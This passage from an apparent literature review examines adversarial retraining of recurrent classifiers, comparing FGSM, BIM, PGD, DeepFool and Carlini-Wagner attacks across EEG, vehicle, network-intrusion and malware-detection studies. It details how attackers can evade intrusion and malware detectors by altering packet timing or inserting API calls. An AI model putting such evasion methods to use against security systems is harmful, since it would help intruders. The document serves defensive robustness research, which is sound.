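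Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, calling the examples "known" and "new". Known examples exist before the defence is applied, and new ones come from attacking the defended model. They used FGSM, BIM and PGD to attack a pre-trained VGG16 network with added dense layers that classifies breast-tissue images as cancer or non-cancer. After adversarial retraining, the model resisted 90% of known examples. The researchers report that new ones could be made "without much difficulty", but give no success rate.

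The kind of test also changed which defence looked best. Two alternatives to retraining used autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, to strip out the added noise. They resisted only 60.4% and 70.5% of known examples, fewer than retraining did. Against new attacks, both did better than retraining, because some of the new examples needed changes large enough for a person to see.

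One reason to expect a large gap in this experiment is that Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues retrained only the dense layers, which hold 770 of the model's 4,694 neurons, and left VGG16 unchanged. Any change to the image that distorts VGG16's output still distorts it after retraining, and the dense layers can only learn to reinterpret the distortions they have been shown. The vehicle loop updates the whole LSTM, so its gap could well be smaller. The numbers from the two image results do not apply to recurrent networks.

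### Seven time-series models on one EEG recording

In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) make the broadest comparison of retrained recurrent classifiers. They trained seven architectures: a plain RNN, an LSTM, a stacked (multilayer) LSTM, a GRU, a convolutional network (CNN), and two hybrids of CNNs and LSTMs, called CNN-LSTM and ConvLSTM. Five of their six tasks are forecasts. The only classification task is to tell whether a person's eyes are open or closed from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity in the brain. All the data for this task come from one continuous recording of 117 seconds.

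They attacked each model with FGSM, BIM and PGD, tuning the budget ε (between 0.1 and 0.3) and the step size (between 0.1 and 0.2) separately for each model and attack. For each pair, they retrained the model on the original training set combined with a perturbed copy, which makes 21 retrained models per dataset. BIM and PGD used five steps during this training. Each cell below gives accuracy under the attack before and after retraining on that same attack.

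| Model | Clean, before retraining | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Stacked LSTM | 0.82 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| GRU | 0.81 | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| RNN | 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| CNN | 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.68 |
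| ConvLSTM | 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.68 |

The retrained LSTM and GRU recover almost everything they lost to FGSM and BIM, but the test examples were probably made against the original models. Galib and Bashyal scored the retrained models on "the original perturbed testing data", which most naturally means that they reused those stored examples. It could also mean that they perturbed the original test data again, but the BIM results make this less likely. After BIM retraining, six of the seven models score at least as high on BIM examples as their originals did on clean data. If those examples were fresh, made against the retrained models, an attack with a budget of at least 0.1 would be having almost no effect.

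The table is therefore best read as a record of stored accuracy. It shows that an LSTM or GRU can learn to classify altered sequences of a kind that the earlier model misclassified, including altered versions of test sequences it never trained on. How the retrained models would do against a new FGSM attack is unknown. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 network's accuracy on stored FGSM examples also came within about two points of its clean accuracy, but a fresh attack still changed almost half of its predictions.

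The plain RNN doesn't fit the claim that all models can recover. Its accuracy on BIM examples fell by seven points after retraining on BIM and by three after retraining on PGD, even though this is the easier test. Before retraining, FGSM lowers the RNN's accuracy by only ten points, compared with 23 for the LSTM and 22 for the GRU, although Galib and Bashyal name the GRU and RNN as the most vulnerable models overall. The LSTM and GRU recover better partly because they had lost more accuracy.

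FGSM did more damage than BIM to every model, although BIM would be expected to do more at the same perturbation limit. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM cannot move far because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. BIM also had enough steps, since five steps of 0.1 can reach a limit of 0.3. When a single-step attack beats an iterative one, it can be a sign of gradient masking, where the model's gradient is a poor guide to the changes that would fool it.

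Unequal budgets could also be the cause, and the forecasting results support this. On the temperature data, FGSM and BIM produce the same error for all seven models, as they should if the budgets are equal and no gradient component changes sign. On the electricity data, FGSM raises the error to between 0.22 and 0.28, but BIM raises it only to between 0.08 and 0.10. For most of the models, the error under FGSM is close to three times the error under BIM, which matches the ratio between the largest and smallest budgets in the study. If the EEG attacks differed in the same way, the results in the BIM column come from a milder attack than those in the FGSM column, and the two shouldn't be compared.

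PGD retraining gained much less, between two and twelve points for the models that improved at all. Galib and Bashyal attribute this to PGD's random starting points. FGSM shifts values in a regular pattern that depends on the true label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern itself, as the image network of Kurakin and colleagues did. Random starts may reduce the gain by making the pattern less regular. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3, a value that starts at the wrong end of its range cannot reach the other end in five steps, so some of the randomness stays in the finished example. Nobody has tested this explanation on the EEG models.

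### Recurrent intrusion detectors

The most direct evidence on recurrent classifiers comes from intrusion detection, but it is seldom clear from the published tests whether the examples were stored or fresh. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020) trained a two-layer LSTM, a CNN and a feed-forward network to separate attacks from normal traffic in two public datasets (UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD). They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and kept the five most useful. Each record describes a single flow, so the LSTM's input probably contained little sequential information.

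The LSTM reached 96% accuracy on both datasets. On UNSW-NB15, FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner each cut that roughly in half, and DeepFool lowered it even more. Abou Khamis and Matrawy then retrained every network on each of the five attacks, which gave 30 models, and tested each model on the attack it had been trained on. They report that robustness improved against all five. They tested on "new adversarial samples that are not used in the training time", so the models could not have memorised them, but this description leaves unclear which network's gradients were used to generate the samples. Their result is therefore only safe to count as evidence of accuracy on stored examples.

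The gains reported for other detectors are just as large. Dang and colleagues report a rise from 37% to over 99% for their vehicle LSTM under FGSM. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 95.3% accuracy on clean traffic and 94.5% under FGSM for a retrained detector of attacks on connected devices. This gap of less than one point cannot be interpreted without knowing whether the FGSM examples were stored or fresh, because it would be remarkable under a fresh attack at a sizeable budget but is unsurprising on stored examples.

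Matching results on FGSM and an iterative attack are also inconclusive. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) retrains several kinds of model, none of them recurrent, to predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans. Its logistic regression model, trained on FGSM examples, has an accuracy of 0.862 on both the FGSM and PGD test sets and predicts 17,725 defaults in each. The second test repeats the first because FGSM and PGD produce the same altered inputs for a linear model.

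Several studies from 2026 attack recurrent detectors without retraining them. Their examples are fresh because they are generated against the same network that is tested, and they show what a retrained detector would have to withstand. In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with 64 units, to classify windows of five consecutive network flows into ten classes. Both reached about 96% on clean data. The numerical features were standardised, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

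Evwiekpaefe, Saidu and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Intrusion Detection System in Internet of Things Resource-Constraint Environment*, compared an LSTM with a smaller GRU on UNSW-NB15, altering only malicious traffic. The LSTM uses attention, which weights time steps by importance. The GRU reads only features preselected by XGBoost, a tree-based method. The two studies scale and select their data differently, so the useful comparison is within each row.

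| Study and model | Accuracy, FGSM at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, PGD at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maseno and colleagues, LSTM | 60.5% | 32.8% |
| Maseno and colleagues, GRU | 51.7% | 35.2% |
| Evwiekpaefe and colleagues, attention LSTM | about 86% | about 43% |
| Evwiekpaefe and colleagues, XGBoost-GRU | about 90% | above 70% |

The attention LSTM looks fairly robust under FGSM and loses half of that accuracy under PGD. The order of the LSTM and GRU in the first study also depends on the attack: the LSTM is ahead by nine points under FGSM and slightly behind under PGD. A fresh FGSM test of a retrained network would share this weakness, so it needs a fresh BIM or PGD test beside it at the same budget. (The figures of Maseno and colleagues at smaller budgets are less reliable. At ε = 0.03 their text gives the LSTM 80.45% under FGSM and their table gives 73.72%.)

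Examples made against one network can also greatly reduce another model's accuracy. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared a CNN, an LSTM and a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees and has no gradient to attack. When they attacked the forest with examples made on the CNN, its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points at ε = 0.01. Stored examples were likewise made against a network other than the retrained one. A retrained network that fails on them certainly has a problem, but passing doesn't show that it can withstand fresh examples made against it.

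### What retraining costs on clean data

Retraining usually lowers clean accuracy by a point or two, or not at all. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 rose from 92.37% to 92.45% after FGSM retraining. The breast-tissue classifier fell from 85.1% to 84.3%. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), FGSM retraining at ε = 0.05 with 20% altered samples in each batch lowered clean accuracy from 0.91 to 0.89 for a phishing detector and from 0.74 to 0.73 for an intrusion detector on UNSW-NB15. Galib and Bashyal don't report clean accuracy after retraining, so retraining could have caused a similar or larger loss on their EEG data.

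An overall figure can also hide changes in how well a detector finds rare attacks. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) retrains detectors that combine convolutional and recurrent layers, adding 5, 10 or 25 adversarial samples for every 100 originals. The attack is neither FGSM nor BIM, but the results on clean data are still informative. Overall performance rose for a hybrid of CNN, LSTM and GRU and fell for a different CNN-LSTM.

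In the first hybrid, recall for backdoor traffic, meaning the share of it that the detector finds, rose from 95% to 98% at the highest ratio. But recall fell from 26% to 11% for fingerprinting, in which an intruder probes a system to identify its software. The test set has only 171 fingerprinting samples, so the detector went from finding about 44 of them to about 19. That loss is too small to show in an average dominated by benign traffic.

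Overall accuracy can also hide missed intrusions when the traffic is adversarially perturbed. Maseno and colleagues' LSTM kept 61% accuracy under FGSM on the full test set, largely because it still recognised most normal traffic. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.05 or lower for distributed denial-of-service, injection and cross-site scripting attacks. A retrained detector could gain many points of robust accuracy by classifying perturbed normal traffic better and still miss almost every perturbed intrusion of these kinds.

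## Tests with attacks left out of training

An intruder may use an attack that the classifier wasn't trained on. Measuring how far retraining protects against such attacks requires retraining a classifier on one attack and testing it on another, and few studies have done this with a recurrent classifier. Li and colleagues tested their vehicle LSTM only with FGSM and BIM and left more complex attacks to future work. Abou Khamis and Matrawy used five attacks on their intrusion detectors but tested each network only on the attack it had trained on. The fullest results come from Dang and colleagues, who added DeepFool to the vehicle experiment in 2025.

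### Four attacks on a vehicle detector

The detector, an LSTM layer of 128 units with a single output, labels each ten-second window as normal or falsified. Dang and colleagues retrained it on FGSM examples and, separately, on BIM examples. They then repeated both runs with the filter that keeps only hard examples, which the current LSTM gets wrong. They didn't train on DeepFool examples in any run.

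Dang and colleagues tested with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and their own variant of DeepFool. Both versions of DeepFool stop when the predicted class changes or after 50 iterations. The variant halves each step, so it can stop closer to the boundary. In the variant, they also clipped every component of the gradient to between −0.95 and 0.95 because they expected exploding gradients to produce very large steps. However, each step's length in their formula is the loss divided by the length of the gradient, so a large gradient already gives a short step.

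The table gives accuracy in percent, with one column for each version of the LSTM.

| Test windows | Original LSTM | Retrained on FGSM | Retrained on hard FGSM examples | Retrained on BIM | Retrained on hard BIM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 97.89 | 99.47 | 99.47 | 99.47 |
| FGSM | 37 | 99.47 | 99.47 | 97.89 | 99.47 |
| BIM | 32 | 96.32 | 99.47 | 99.47 | 99.47 |
| DeepFool | 1 | 63.68 | 98.95 | 25.26 | 93.16 |
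| DeepFool variant | 1 | 65.26 | 99.47 | 14.74 | 94.21 |

Robustness carried over well between FGSM and BIM but much less well to DeepFool. When Dang and colleagues used the filter, every DeepFool score rose above 93%.

The stated size of the test set is 189 windows, but the percentages fit 190. For example, 63.68% is 121 of 190, and no whole number of windows out of 189 gives that figure. A tenth of the 1,894 windows is 189.4, so the software may have rounded up. One window is therefore worth about 0.53 percentage points, and the scores of 98.95% and 99.47% differ by one window. The two plain retraining runs differ by 73 windows under DeepFool and by 96 under the variant.

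The column for the original LSTM is probably not comparable with the others. Its four attack scores are exactly 100 minus the success rates that Dang and colleagues report elsewhere for attacks on falsified windows alone. Its clean score of 100% also doesn't match the 98.95% they give for the original LSTM with the same optimiser. The original LSTM's scores therefore seem to cover only falsified windows, while the retrained models' scores cover both classes. About half of the 190 windows are normal. An LSTM that classified nearly all of those correctly could not score as low as 14.74%, so DeepFool must have changed normal windows too.

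Dang and colleagues don't report missed intrusions and false alarms separately, so it is hard to tell how many intrusions a retrained detector would miss. The FGSM-retrained LSTM misclassified 69 windows under DeepFool. If all 69 were intrusions, it caught only about 26 of some 95. If all 69 were normal, it caught every intrusion but raised 69 false alarms.

### Why BIM retraining did worse

Plain BIM retraining protected less well against DeepFool than FGSM retraining did, although one would expect it to give broader protection because BIM is usually the stronger attack. Dang and colleagues don't discuss its low scores, and all the explanations below are conjecture.

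BIM was only slightly stronger than FGSM in this experiment, fooling the original LSTM on 68% of falsified windows compared with 63%. The small difference could explain why BIM retraining had no clear advantage, but not why it did so much worse.

BIM also changed fewer values than DeepFool on the original LSTM, averaging about 2,700 per window compared with about 6,600. FGSM changed about 4,300. Retraining on BIM examples may therefore not have exposed the LSTM to changes in many of the values that DeepFool alters. These could be values at early time steps, where a recurrent network's gradients tend to be very small, but Dang and colleagues don't report which time steps each attack changed.

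Another possible cause is how far each attack moves the input. With one output score, the gradients of the loss and the score lie along the same line, so the L2 versions of FGSM and BIM start in the same direction as DeepFool. In the two-step network from the earlier worked example, DeepFool moves the input from (0.3, 0.2) to about (0.222, 0.030) and stops just across the boundary. The L2 version of FGSM with a budget of 0.283 continues along the same line to about (0.182, −0.057), where the score is −0.234. An LSTM trained on distant examples like this one could learn to recognise them without correcting its mistakes closer to the original input. FGSM retraining has the same problem, but BIM may make it worse because its extra steps move the input further into the wrong class.

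The stopping rule used accuracy under FGSM, which may also have put BIM retraining at a disadvantage. If the LSTM trained on BIM reached a high FGSM score sooner, it would have had fewer rounds of training.

Filtering for hard examples raised the BIM-retrained LSTM's score under DeepFool from 48 windows to 177, although the training attack and budget stayed the same. The amount of training or the choice of examples therefore seems a more likely cause of the low score without the filter than the direction or spread of BIM's changes. Chance may also have played a part, since Dang and colleagues report only one result per model and no variation between runs. Several runs with different random seeds and a fixed number of rounds would show whether FGSM retraining transfers better to DeepFool.

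### How an attack without a budget can fail

The score of 98.95% under DeepFool (188 of 190 windows) is surprising because DeepFool has no limit on the size of its changes. A large enough change always exists, because the attacker could replace every value in a falsified window with the values of a normal window that the LSTM classifies correctly. Retraining can make the necessary change larger but not impossible. On the image networks of Thakur and colleagues, fresh DeepFool attacks succeeded 99% of the time after retraining. Something other than robustness must have contributed to the vehicle LSTM's score.

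Dang and colleagues don't state whether they ran DeepFool again on each retrained model, so they may have tested it on stored examples. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, which makes a stored DeepFool example easy to correct. In the two-step network, raising the score's offset from −0.3 to −0.27 corrects the stored DeepFool example, but the network still misclassifies the stored FGSM example at (0.1, 0.0).

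The plain BIM result fits this explanation less well. If the examples were stored, that LSTM was right on almost every clean window and almost every BIM example, yet wrong on three quarters of the DeepFool examples, which probably lie roughly between the clean windows and the BIM examples. An LSTM could produce this pattern only if retraining bent its decision boundary considerably, because a linear classifier that gives two points the same class also gives that class to every point between them.

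If the DeepFool examples were fresh, the attack must have run out of iterations or lost its way. Fifty is not an unusually generous limit. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* allows DeepFool 100 iterations on a feed-forward intrusion detector. But 50 iterations should still be enough if the gradient is useful. With the usual logistic loss and a score s in favour of the correct class, the linear approximation predicts that a full step in Dang and colleagues' formula lowers s by

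(1 + eˢ) · log(1 + e⁻ˢ)

This is between 1 and 1.39 for every positive s. The variant takes half of each step, so 50 iterations should lower the score by at least 25. At a score of 25, the LSTM gives the wrong class a probability of about one in 70 billion, so few windows should need more than 50 iterations.

Rounding could also stop DeepFool if the LSTM is very confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability can round to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17. The computed loss is then zero, so DeepFool's step has zero length and the input stays unchanged. Retraining for 30 epochs on the same few hundred windows could produce such scores, although nobody has checked this on the vehicle LSTM.

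The distances that Dang and colleagues report suggest that small gradients may have affected even the original model. Their average L2 distance for the L2 version of FGSM is 67.32, which is impossible with a budget of 13 unless the figures are squared distances. A full step would then have a squared length of 169 in every window, so many steps must have been shorter, either because the gradient was close to zero or because the software clipped the results to a valid range.

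The same reading of the figures gives a typical DeepFool change of about 7.3 on the original LSTM and about 6.2 for the variant, both well within the training budget of 13. If changes of that size still fooled the BIM-retrained LSTM, it was not robust even within that budget, despite scoring 99.47% under BIM. If DeepFool needed much larger changes after retraining, then retraining did make the model more robust, even though it scored only 25.26%. Dang and colleagues report the sizes only for the original model, so either could be true.

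The DeepFool scores may also reflect a second defence. Besides retraining the LSTM, Dang and colleagues added FGSM and BIM perturbations to the test windows to disrupt the attacker's changes. They don't state how large these perturbations were or which label they used to compute them. True labels aren't available in deployment, so a detector would have to use its own prediction and push each window away from the predicted class.

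The two-step network shows why this could work especially well against DeepFool. Suppose the detector adds an FGSM perturbation of size 0.05 before its final decision.

| Input | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.3, 0.2) | 0.365 | 0.232 |
| DeepFool example, (0.222, 0.030) | −0.022 | 0.119 |
| FGSM example, (0.1, 0.0) | −0.200 | −0.052 |

The true class is positive, so the extra perturbation corrects the DeepFool example and leaves the clean input correct, but does not correct the FGSM example. An attacker could overcome this defence by moving the input slightly further past the boundary. If something similar happened in the vehicle test, part of the 98.95% would come from DeepFool stopping early rather than from retraining the LSTM.

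### Overlapping windows from one drive

The test data raise a separate problem. Dang and colleagues cut their windows from about 32 minutes of driving in one car. The first window covers seconds 1 to 10 and the second covers seconds 2 to 11, so neighbouring windows share nine of their ten seconds. Both vehicle papers report a split of 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, but not whether the windows were divided at random or by time.

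With a random split, a test window has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two nearest neighbours in the training set, along with an average of about 14 of the 18 windows that overlap it. The falsified second may differ from one window to the next, but the surrounding traffic is almost the same. The LSTM could therefore learn the traffic of this particular drive and detect any departure from it. The retraining data would also include altered versions of windows nearly identical to the test windows. Both effects could raise every score in the table, including those under DeepFool.

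A split by time would avoid most of this overlap, but the test set would be very small. A run of 190 consecutive windows covers only 199 seconds of driving, enough for about 20 windows that don't overlap. Even a perfect score on 20 independent windows is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The overlap is less likely to explain the differences between the retrained models, since all of them presumably used the same split. Even with any help from the overlap, the BIM-retrained LSTM scored only 25.26% under DeepFool. But the overlap weakens the claim that the best model would stay above 98% on another drive or in another car. A better test would use different drives for training and testing, or at least leave a ten-second gap between the training and test recordings.

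### Transfer in other classifiers

Other work on recurrent detectors adds little evidence about transfer because it usually tests the attack used in training. In *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems*, a typical example, training an LSTM on clean and FGSM examples together raised its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.02 from 95.15% to 99.39%. The retrained LSTM classified all 405 normal samples correctly and caught 87 of 90 anomalies. FGSM had done little damage even before retraining, so the result is little evidence of how the LSTM would handle a stronger or different attack.

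Broader tests of time-series classifiers have mostly used non-recurrent architectures. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) trains on natural samples and examples from 40-step PGD, then tests with six attacks, including FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, on data from the UCR Archive, a collection of 128 time-series datasets. This is closer to the tests needed for recurrent classifiers, but the models the paper names, InceptionTime and ResNet18, are convolutional.

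The transfer between FGSM and BIM has a parallel outside recurrent networks. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, models trained on FGSM performed almost identically under PGD, and vice versa. Accuracies on the two attacks were between 0.867 and 0.882 for a neural network and between 0.868 and 0.898 for a transformer. These models have curved decision boundaries, so the match is more informative than the one for logistic regression. However, FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the sign or direction of the same gradient up to a fixed budget, so a classifier that resists one of them faces only a mild test when attacked with another.

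Attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, which search for a small change without a fixed budget, can lower a classifier's score more than fixed-budget attacks do. The review *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* cites an adversarially trained intrusion detector that scored over 98% under FGSM and PGD but 71.56% under Carlini-Wagner.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text-message spam, compares two versions of BERT, a transformer language model. One was trained on a small set of attacks that included inserting extra characters, and the other on the full set. The difference between their scores on an attack missing from the small set shows how much the first version lost by not training on it. This gap was at most 2.3 points for five attacks of the same kind as character insertion. It was 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 points for homoglyphs, which are characters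 that look alike but have different codes.

A model may score low because the attack is hard for any model to resist or because the model did not train on it. Comparison with a fully trained model separates these two reasons. Dang and colleagues had no LSTM trained on DeepFool for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the BIM-retrained LSTM's 74-point drop, from 99.47% under BIM to 25.26% under DeepFool, would disappear if DeepFool examples were added to its training data.

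## Attackers who target the retrained model

Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence and runs it against the defended model. Adversarial retraining changes only the weights, so the basic adaptive attack against it is a strong gradient attack on the retrained network. Two studies from 2019 tried this on LSTMs. The LSTM became steadily harder to fool in one study, but almost nine in ten altered inputs still fooled it in the other.

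No later study appears to have repeated either experiment. In 2026, Raj and colleagues attacked an LSTM intrusion detector but did not retrain it, and they listed adversarial training and adaptive attackers as future work.

### A network-flow detector that became harder to fool

In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), Hartl, Bachl and colleagues trained an LSTM with three layers of 512 units to detect attacks in network flows, where a flow is the sequence of packets exchanged over one connection. The LSTM reads 15 features per packet, including its length, the delay since the previous packet, the port numbers and control flags. It classifies the flow after every packet, so it can raise an alarm before the flow ends. On CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of more than two million flows, it classified 99.7% of flows correctly.

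The attacker in this study may increase packet lengths and delays but change nothing else. A shorter packet could not carry the same data, and a shorter delay might be physically impossible. The attacker also cannot change the victim's replies, except in botnet and backdoor traffic, where the attacker controls the infected machine too.

Hartl and colleagues relied mainly on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which here minimises

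d(X, X̃) + κ · max(Z(X̃), δ)

X is the original flow, X̃ is the altered one, and Z is the LSTM's raw score, which is positive when the LSTM classifies the flow as an attack. The distance d is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all values, measured in standard deviations. With δ set to −0.2, the attack aims for a confidence of 55% that the flow is benign. The small margin allows for random delays on the way to the victim.

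The constant κ determines how large a change is worth making. If a flow starts with a score of 3, the attack's objective is 3κ when the flow is left unchanged and d − 0.2κ when it is disguised. Disguising the flow gives the lower value only if d is below 3.2κ, which is 3.2 for κ = 1 and 16 for κ = 5. A larger κ therefore makes the attack succeed on more flows, at greater distances. Hartl and colleagues disguised about 80% of attack flows at distances they considered acceptable.

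FGSM was the fastest and weakest attack tested. With a max-norm budget matched to the average change made by Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and PGD both fooled the LSTM less often than Carlini-Wagner did. Raising PGD's budget barely helped, which suggests that poor search limited it more than the budget did.

### The Adversarial Robustness Score

To compare detectors by how large a change it takes to fool them, Hartl and colleagues proposed the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS). The tester finds the smallest change that disguises each attack flow, counts the distance as infinite if the attack finds none, and sorts the N distances from smallest to largest. The score is the mean of the smaller half:

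ARS = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m, where m is N/2, rounded up

If six flows have distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 4, ∞ and ∞, the ARS is the mean of the first three, which is 1. If retraining then makes the third and fourth flows impossible to disguise, the ARS becomes infinite, although the first two are as easy to disguise as before. The ARS can therefore be infinite even when an attacker succeeds on almost half of all flows. The original LSTM already had an infinite ARS for port scans through a firewall, even though attacks could lower its recall to about 66%. Hartl and colleagues suggest also looking at the share of disguised flows in such cases.

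For retraining, they added one Carlini-Wagner example, labelled as an attack, for every attack flow. On CIC-IDS-2017 this raised the share of attack flows in the training data from about 25% to 40%. After every ten epochs, they ran ten more iterations of the attack on all the altered flows against the current LSTM. No example was therefore more than ten epochs out of date, unlike in the vehicle loop described earlier, which fills its repository with old examples.

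During retraining, the ARS rose gradually for the attack types the researchers plotted, all from the UNSW-NB15 dataset. On both datasets, the researchers soon could not disguise a significant number of flows in most attack categories. Accuracy after 50 epochs was about the same as before retraining. Recall rose and precision fell slightly, which they attributed to the larger share of attack flows in training.

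The extent of the attack's search is less clear. Fifty epochs allow only about five updates of ten iterations each, and Hartl and colleagues note that a large κ requires smaller steps and more iterations. They don't say whether they ran a full search with rising κ for each point on the ARS curve, or whether the flows came from the training or the test set. A short search would overestimate the distances and make the LSTM look more robust than it was.

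They also tried the much simpler defence of training an LSTM without packet lengths and delays, which leaves this attacker nothing to change. Flow accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017 fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%, but errors more than doubled, from 3 to 7 in every 1,000 flows. Accuracy per packet fell further, from 99.1% to 96.7%, so the two features seem to matter most early in a flow, when the LSTM has seen little else. Removing them only for packets sent by the attacker kept packet accuracy at 98%, but botnets could still manipulate traffic in the other direction.

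Hartl and colleagues expect the growing distances to eventually make attacks impractical. That depends on how much the intruder can change the traffic. *TANTRA* (2021) reports that changing packet delays alone evaded three intrusion detectors, none of them described as adversarially retrained, in 99.99% of cases on average.

### A malware detector that stayed easy to fool

In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) tested an LSTM that detects malware from its API calls, the requests a running program makes to Windows, such as opening a file. The LSTM has 128 units, reads sequences of 140 calls and distinguishes 314 types of call. It flags the whole program if it classifies any sequence as malicious.

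Deleting or changing a call could break the malware, so the attacker only inserts calls. At each step, the attack picks a random position in the window and uses the Jacobian to choose the call whose insertion best matches the direction that lowers the malicious score. Each insertion pushes later calls back by one position, and the last one moves into the next window. The attack repeats this until the classifier labels the window benign or 93 calls have been inserted. At that limit, only 47 of the 140 calls in a window are original, so the program's record of calls could grow to about three times its original length.

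Rosenberg and colleagues retrained the LSTM once, after replacing 14,000 of its 27,000 malicious training samples with adversarial versions. In their method description, they say half of these came from white-box attacks and half from black-box attacks on a substitute GRU, but in their conclusion they mention only black-box examples. They measured adversarial recall, the percentage of altered malware that the defended system detects.

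The table includes two ensembles, each of which averages the scores of nine LSTMs. The values without a defence follow from the attacks' success rates on the original LSTM.

| Defence | Random insertions | White-box | Black-box | Best adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.03% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 91.81% |
| Adversarial retraining | 99.09% | 48.32% | 12.39% | 11.16% | 91.81% |
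| Sequence squeezing | 99.14% | 86.96% | 48.57% | 38.76% | 90.81% |
| Ensemble, ordinary training | 84.54% | 47.91% | 73.00% | 19.65% | 92.59% |
| Ensemble, adversarial training | 99.57% | 47.92% | 73.02% | 21.17% | 92.97% |

The retrained LSTM caught nearly all the malware with random insertions, but only 11.16% of malware under the adaptive attack, the lowest of any defence in the study. It catches about 85% of unaltered malware, judging by its clean accuracy and false positive rate.

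The adaptive attack on the retrained LSTM is the white-box attack run on its new weights. The separate white-box column must therefore report something else, apparently results on stored examples made against the original LSTM. If so, the gap between stored and fresh examples is 37 points for this recurrent classifier. Earlier work measured this gap only on image networks.

Training on adversarial examples may have contributed little even to the 48.32%. An ensemble that had never trained on any caught 47.91% under the same attack, and adding them raised this by only 0.01 points. Nearly half of the stored examples thus seem to fail against any LSTM other than the one they were made for. Under the adaptive attack, adversarial examples raised the ensemble's recall from 19.65% to 21.17%, a small gain, but one against the type of attacker considered in this section.

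The black-box column is harder to explain. The retrained LSTM detected only 12.39% of these examples, far fewer than under the white-box attack, which is a warning sign. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that examples able to fool two different networks differ in kind from other adversarial examples. Alternatively, the two columns may report different kinds of test. The black-box attack checks the target's classification after each insertion, so rerunning it on the retrained LSTM would produce new examples and a result close to that of the adaptive attack. The paper doesn't make clear which network supplied those classifications.

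Rosenberg and colleagues propose sequence squeezing, a defense that leaves the LSTM's weights unchanged. It groups API calls that programs use in similar contexts, such as two variants of the same function, and replaces each call with a representative of its group, which reduces the number of call types from 314 to 157. The LSTM scores both the original and the squeezed sequence, and the system raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than 0.18. To evade detection, the adaptive attacker inserts only calls from the reduced set and attacks both sequences until their scores agree, giving up after ten rounds.

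Squeezing did best under adaptive attack, but still let through 61% of the altered malware. An attacker with three altered programs would get at least one past it about 94% of the time, if the outcomes were independent. The limit of ten rounds may have favoured squeezing, since an attacker allowed more rounds could succeed more often. *Sequence Squeezing* (2021), a later conference version, reports that the method cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. In the 2019 results, effectiveness was that low only for the white-box attack that ignores the defence.

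### What could explain the opposite results

The two experiments differ in at least four ways.

| | Hartl and colleagues | Rosenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training examples | Updated every ten epochs | Made once |
| Input | Mostly numerical packet features | API calls of 314 types |
| Permitted changes | Longer packets and delays, with no fixed limit on size | Up to 93 inserted calls per window of 140 |
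| Measure of success | Size of the change needed | Share of altered malware caught |

The same retrained model could look like a failure on one measure and a success on the other. Suppose four short malicious programs need 2, 3, 5 and 8 inserted calls to evade the original LSTM, and 20, 30, 50 and 100 to evade the retrained one. With a limit of 93 insertions, the retrained LSTM catches only one program in four, but an ARS that counts insertions rises from 2.5 to 25. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how many insertions were needed to evade the retrained LSTM, so they may have missed such an improvement. But the measures are unlikely to be the whole explanation. By the end, Hartl and colleagues could disguise hardly any flows in most categories, so their LSTM would also have scored well on the share caught, provided that their search was thorough.

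Repeated retraining is a plausible cause. After its single round, the malware LSTM scored higher on what appear to be stored examples than on fresh ones. The gradual rise of the ARS also suggests that later rounds help. But the flow LSTM also accumulated more training over those rounds, and neither study compared one round with several for the same number of epochs.

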